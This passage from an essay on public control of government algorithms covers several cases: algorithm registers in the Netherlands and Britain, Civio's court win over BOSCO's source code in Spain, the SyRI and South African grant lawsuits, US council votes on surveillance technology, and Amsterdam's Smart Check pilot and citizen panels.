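It is harder to say how many systems are missing from the register. The best evidence is *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a 2024 inventory of AI at 70 government bodies by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office. The auditors counted 433 AI systems, including experiments, and found only 5% in the register. Dutch senators, in questions published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's publication service, took the 5% to refer to high-risk systems, where a gap matters most. The ministries then promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. Without a new inventory, nobody outside the government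 can tell whether the 41 now listed are all of them.

Local governments register their algorithms less consistently. In June 2026, 148 of the 342 Dutch municipalities listed none, including Maastricht and Zwolle, while Amsterdam listed 69. Residents of a town with no entries can't tell whether it uses no algorithms or its staff haven't described them yet. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called for a legal duty to register in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025). It also noted that authorities had assessed the effect on fundamental rights for only 5% of the listed algorithms.

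Britain made its algorithm register compulsory for central government in 2024. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that the total later reached 125, after departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. Tesseract Academy's private collection, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, held 136 records from 73 public bodies in August 2026.

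The British departments met their target, but they had drawn up the list of tools themselves, so any tool they overlooked did not count as missing. The target also left out the public bodies attached to each department. Councils and police forces do not have to publish records. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows authorities to withhold information that would harm law enforcement or a firm's commercial interests, or help people game the system. A benefit office that bought its fraud model from a company could try to withhold information on all three grounds.

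Neither register gives its readers any power over the systems in it. A complete register would meet the first of Bogiatzis-Gibbons's conditions for weak democratic control, which is that citizens know each system exists and what it is for. Its most useful readers are probably journalists, opposition politicians and lawyers, who can use an entry to start asking questions. British officials have also examined whether the records raise public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is a doubtful aim for a register, because a government could raise trust by listing only its most harmless tools.

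### Access to the code: BOSCO

A Spanish foundation tried to go further and read the program itself. Spain gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. A customer applies to an electricity company, which enters the household's details into a government program called BOSCO. The program checks the details against official records and shows the company a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. The company never sees the customer's tax data, which protects her privacy. But if the flag is red, the customer usually doesn't learn the reason either, so she can complain to the consumer authorities but doesn't know what to complain about.

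In 2018 Civio, a foundation that investigates public bodies, asked for BOSCO's documentation and source code. It won access to the technical description and the test results, but not to the code. In 2019 it reported that BOSCO was wrongly turning down widows and requiring large families to give a consent that the rules did not mention.

Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that 1.1 million people were getting the discount, out of 5.5 million who might have qualified. The previous government had expected 2.5 million to get it. Civio also blamed the complicated application process and the lack of information about refusals, so the shortfall does not measure how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

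The ministry for ecological transition, which is responsible for BOSCO, argued that the state owned the copyright and that publishing the code would be dangerous. An official at the industry ministry, whose unit runs the program for the ecological transition ministry, warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach data about applicants' disabilities or victims of domestic violence. Spain's transparency council and two lower courts sided with the government. The appeal court added that BOSCO was only a tool, and that people could still challenge the decisions made with it.

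On 11 September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) overruled them all in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright, but gave this little weight because the state had written the program for a public task and did not sell it. They also accepted that disclosure makes a program's flaws more serious. But that is true of every program, so if it were enough to justify secrecy, nobody would ever have a right to see public code. Outside experts might also find flaws before attackers did. The judges mentioned Spain's Covid contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published.

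The government had offered an explanation of how BOSCO worked, but the court held that this was not enough. The law sets the rules for the discount and BOSCO translates them into code, so only someone who reads the code can check the translation exactly. The court thought such checks especially important because refusals came without reasons, because a mistake in an automatic program recurs in every similar case, and because Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. It did not decide whether the errors Civio reported were real.

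According to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, the government had still not handed over the code by the end of the year, more than three months later, and Civio planned to have the ruling enforced in 2026. Such delays are common in Spain. By Civio's count, central government bodies ignored 324 rulings by transparency authorities between 2015 and March 2025, and regional and local bodies ignored another 942.

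Even if the government delivers the code to Civio promptly, the public might not get to read it, because the court suggested that the government could protect its interests by making Civio promise not to publish it. Other citizens would then have to rely on Civio's account of the code. They would still be better off than before, because Civio has no reason to hide a mistake and can describe one in plain language, such as "the program refuses widows who qualify".

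Reading the code works well for BOSCO because people wrote its rules. With a machine-learning fraud model, the code would mostly show how engineers had trained it, while the scores depend on thousands or millions of numbers that the training produced. Civio would need the model itself and permission to run test cases on it. It could then enter the details of a thousand invented widows and see how the model scored them. Test cases would help with BOSCO too, but reading the code might also reveal a rule that nobody would have thought to test.

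### Courts that stopped a system

Civio won the right to look at a program, while a coalition of civil rights groups in the Netherlands went to court to end one called SyRI, short for System Risk Indication. SyRI combined data from tax offices, benefit agencies, municipalities and other bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, education and health insurance. An agency replaced the names with codes and ran the data through a risk model. If the model flagged someone, analysts at the ministry reviewed the case and could send a report to the authority concerned. The government did not tell people it had reported them, and it refused to publish the model or its risk indicators because it feared that fraudsters would adapt.

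Authorities had used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In Rotterdam, protests by residents and a trade union led the mayor to stop a local project in 2019. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance, because neither the court nor the people whose data went into SyRI could check how it worked. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

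Parliament had passed the law authorising SyRI without a single vote against it, although the country's data protection regulator and its main legal adviser, the Council of State, had both raised objections. Only a lawsuit stopped the system. The lawsuit is the kind of contestation Pettit has in mind, because it let a minority that parliament had overlooked bring its complaint before people who had to answer it.

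The court ruled against the law because its safeguards were poor, but it did not rule out scoring citizens in general. Other fraud models therefore stayed in use, and the government could try again. In June 2024 the Dutch Senate passed a broader law on data sharing between public bodies, which its opponents called "Super SyRI".

South Africa's case concerned far more people. In 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, for people with almost no income. New rules in April 2022 allowed applications only online and, in many cases, made the result of an automated check final. The check searched government databases and the applicant's bank account, and counted any deposit as income.

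Suppose a woman borrows R700 from a neighbour to pay for a funeral. The money passes through her account and puts her above the R624 income limit, so the system refuses her the grant. She can appeal, but only online. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by legal scholar Mark Gaffley. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people needed the grant. The new rules had also lowered the income limit for a few months, so the automated checks probably don't explain the whole fall. The government saved billions of rands, which gave it little reason to look for wrong refusals.

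The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement that campaigns for the grant, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court held that several of the rules were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Wits University explains that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but the state must make sure they respect constitutional rights.

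The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends the order, so a woman whom the system wrongly refused in January 2025 could win her case and still not benefit until at least 19 months after the refusal. The SyRI judgment took effect at once because the Dutch government decided not to appeal, but claimants can't count on a government doing that.

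An ordinary claimant could not have managed either lawsuit alone. The groups behind them had lawyers, money and the patience to collect evidence for years. Someone who has lost R370 a month has none of these, which is one reason to let organisations sue on behalf of people they don't formally represent.

### Votes before the police may buy

Several American cities try to prevent such lawsuits by voting on a technology before the government uses it. San Diego's experience shows why. In 2016 its council agreed to install thousands of new streetlights, without realising that it was also voting on police surveillance. The streetlights were mainly meant to save energy and study traffic, but they had cameras, and the police began to use the footage in 2018. Most residents heard about this only in 2019, and after protests the mayor had the cameras switched off in 2020.

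More than 20 American cities and counties now have laws meant to rule this out, many based on a template that the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, has promoted since 2016. Before a department buys or uses surveillance technology, it has to describe what the technology does, what it costs and whom it might harm, and propose rules for its use. Residents can comment at a public hearing before the elected council votes. The department must also report every year on how it used the technology. Green wants a similar process for all important government algorithms.

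San Diego passed such a law in 2022 and set up a privacy board of residents and experts to advise on proposals. In 2023 the police asked for about 500 streetlights with cameras and number plate readers. The board recommended rejection, but the council approved the plan that August. The council narrowed the law in early 2024, after city departments complained that the reviews took too long. The new procedure gave residents much more than they had in 2016, since they knew what the council was voting on and who voted for it, but the cameras they had protested against still gained a larger role.

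No national body counts council votes on police systems, but councils seem to refuse particular systems rarely. A high approval rate is as hard to interpret as a high rate of agreement between officials and an algorithm. Councils may approve whatever the police want, but the police may also drop plans they expect to lose, and councils often approve a system only after shortening the time the police can keep the data. To judge the procedure, one would have to compare what the police first wanted with what they eventually got, and count the plans they never submitted.

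The clearest refusals are bans on whole technologies. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, and Boston passed a similar ban in 2020. Both cities acted before police used the technology routinely, so the departments had to change little about how they worked.

Voters can also loosen these laws, which is a form of public control even though it makes later control harder. In March 2024 San Franciscans approved Proposition E, which lets the police use many new surveillance technologies for up to a year before the city's elected board approves their rules for them. The board can still stop a system during that year, but if it does nothing, the police can now go ahead, which they couldn't do before. Civil rights groups opposed the measure, but it passed with about 54% of the vote.

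Such a law works only if staff recognise what it covers. Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft studied Seattle's law in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found that, in some notable cases, city employees described a surveillance system without noticing that it relied on algorithms. A councillor who reads such a description will not ask about error rates. The laws also cover only surveillance, so a benefit office could usually start scoring families without a vote. In New York, a 2020 law requires the police to publish their rules for surveillance technology but gives the council no vote on them, so it is closer to a register.

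### Smart Check and the council of benefit recipients

Councillors seldom live on benefits, and people who do may notice problems that councillors miss. Amsterdam asked some benefit recipients about Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate (Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, 2025).

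The city had studied the Dutch childcare scandal and wanted to do better. Its engineers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They used 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, gender and age. They also paid outside experts to review the work. When they tested the model for bias, they found that it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. They then changed the weights of the training examples until most of this difference disappeared.

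The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members opposed the model, partly because they feared discrimination. The city still piloted Smart Check in 2023 on about 1,600 real applications.

In the pilot, the model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the caseworkers did, but didn't find more of the cases that deserved an investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023.

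The Participation Council got the result it wanted, but its advice did not prevent the pilot. Smart Check ended because it did badly in a test the city had designed itself, and an elected politician was willing to accept the outcome. The council's opposition may have made the bad result harder to explain away. A less scrupulous city could have kept the model despite the same advice and figures.

The members were right to worry about discrimination, though they could not have predicted which groups the model would treat unfairly, and the engineers didn't predict it either. Their objection also went beyond what a pilot can test, to questions that an elected council can answer. Even if Smart Check had been accurate and equally fair to every group, a benefit recipient could still have asked why the city spent money on finding people who get too much and not people who get too little.

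### Disputing a camera's decision

Amsterdam also lets people dispute individual decisions. Cars with cameras read the number plates of parked vehicles and check them against a national parking register. A driver who has not paid within five minutes of the scan faces a fine. Before the city issues it, an inspector looks at four photographs to see whether the plate was read correctly and whether the driver was, for example, unloading. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter to check. A driver who is fined has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs.

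This arrangement is good for finding individual mistakes, and it leaves the driver far better off than a Spanish widow with a red flag. The driver knows she has been fined, sees the evidence, and doesn't need to understand computer vision to point out that she was carrying a sofa into a house. A free service will object on her behalf.

But a successful appeal cancels one fine without changing the system. The same cars also look for stolen vehicles and collect data on how full the streets are, and the city has explored using them to detect rubbish and untaxed advertising. Residents who object to these other uses can't challenge them through an appeal, because they have no fine to appeal against.

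Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, explored how a city could also open such systems to wider disputes. They made a video about an imaginary camera car designed for this purpose, showed it to 17 civil servants who work with AI in Amsterdam, and interviewed them. From the interviews, they identified three difficulties: the people who take part may not represent the city, new forms of participation have to fit with existing democratic bodies, and the city lacks the capacity to develop and run its AI responsibly. The civil servants know the practical obstacles well, but they have a stake in how much power residents get, and the researchers did not interview residents for this study.

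Fitting in with existing bodies depends partly on who may decide. If a neighbourhood meeting votes against rubbish detection and the elected city council votes for it, the council has the better claim to speak for Amsterdam. The meeting can still be useful if the council has to answer its objections before voting. Appeals could also help, and the city could publish their success rates by street without asking anyone to attend a meeting. If drivers win 40% of their appeals in one street and 5% elsewhere, the street probably has confusing signs or the inspectors are missing something.

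### Who takes part, and does their advice count?

Organisers often choose panels by lottery so that the usual activists don't dominate. A lottery makes a panel resemble the whole population, but that isn't always what's needed. Suppose 4% of a city's adults receive welfare, and the city picks 30 adults at random to discuss a fraud model. On average, only 1.2 of them will be on welfare, and there is a 29% chance that none will be (0.96³⁰). Amsterdam's Participation Council has the opposite weakness, because its members know the benefit system well but can't claim to speak for taxpayers.

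People who accept an invitation also differ from those who decline it. A mother with three casual jobs may decline because she can't spare the weekends. Organisers can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by paying participants and providing childcare.

Ordinary people can handle the subject if they get enough time. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries of 18 people each, held in Coventry and Manchester in 2019. They spent five days on whether AI systems should give priority to accuracy or to explaining their decisions. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight for recruitment and criminal justice. This roughly matches Robbins's distinction between outputs that need a justification and outputs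 that don't. Britain's data protection regulator drew on the jurors' views for its guidance, but was free to ignore them.

Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research articles for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) and found that most AI projects consult people on details, but few let them decide whether to build the system or what it is for. Their review was not limited to governments. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found more hopeful results when it studied citizens' panels on all subjects for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). In about three quarters of the 55 cases with data, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. This may overstate the panels' influence, because authorities that follow a panel's advice are more likely to keep a record of doing so, and a panel may recommend things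 that the authority already wanted.

Making advice fully binding would give the final decision to 30 people chosen by lot, whom voters can't remove. A weaker rule would still give advisers some power. If a panel or a council of benefit recipients rejected a system, the authority could go ahead only after an elected body had debated the objections and voted in public. In Amsterdam, this would have forced the city's politicians to take a position on Smart Check before the pilot, when the model still appeared fair.

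### Power, timing and knowledge

The arrangements differ most in whether anyone can stop a system, and in when they can do it.

| Arrangement | Who acts | Before or after use? | Can they stop the system? | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | The authority publishes, and anyone can read | Mostly after | No | Where to look, and what may be missing |
| Access to code | A watchdog such as Civio | After | No | Programming, and the rules the program should follow |
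| Lawsuit | Affected people or organisations, then judges | Mostly after | Yes, subject to appeal | The law, and evidence of how the system works |
| Council vote | Elected councillors, after a public hearing | Before, for new systems | Yes | What the technology does and whom it may harm |
| Appeal against a fine | The driver | After | No, only the fine | The facts of her own case |
| Council of benefit recipients | Recipients and their advocates | Before | No, they advise | Life on benefits, and the outline of the model |
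| Citizens' panel | Residents chosen by lot | Usually before | No, they advise | Nothing at first, as experts brief them |

Judges who review a system already in use can examine what it has done, but harm builds up before they rule. A program that wrongly refuses 1,000 households a month will have refused 36,000 by the time a three-year lawsuit ends. Councillors who vote before a system is used can prevent that harm, but they have to rely on forecasts, which often come from the department that wants the system. If Amsterdam's politicians had voted on Smart Check before the pilot, they would have seen tests in which most of the bias had gone.

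Elected bodies could approve a system for a limited time. A city council might allow a fraud model for one year, on condition that the benefit office checks a random sample of claims and publishes the results a month before the approval expires. The councillors would then hear from families the model had flagged and vote again, with evidence they did not have the first time. If they did not vote, the office would have to switch the model off.
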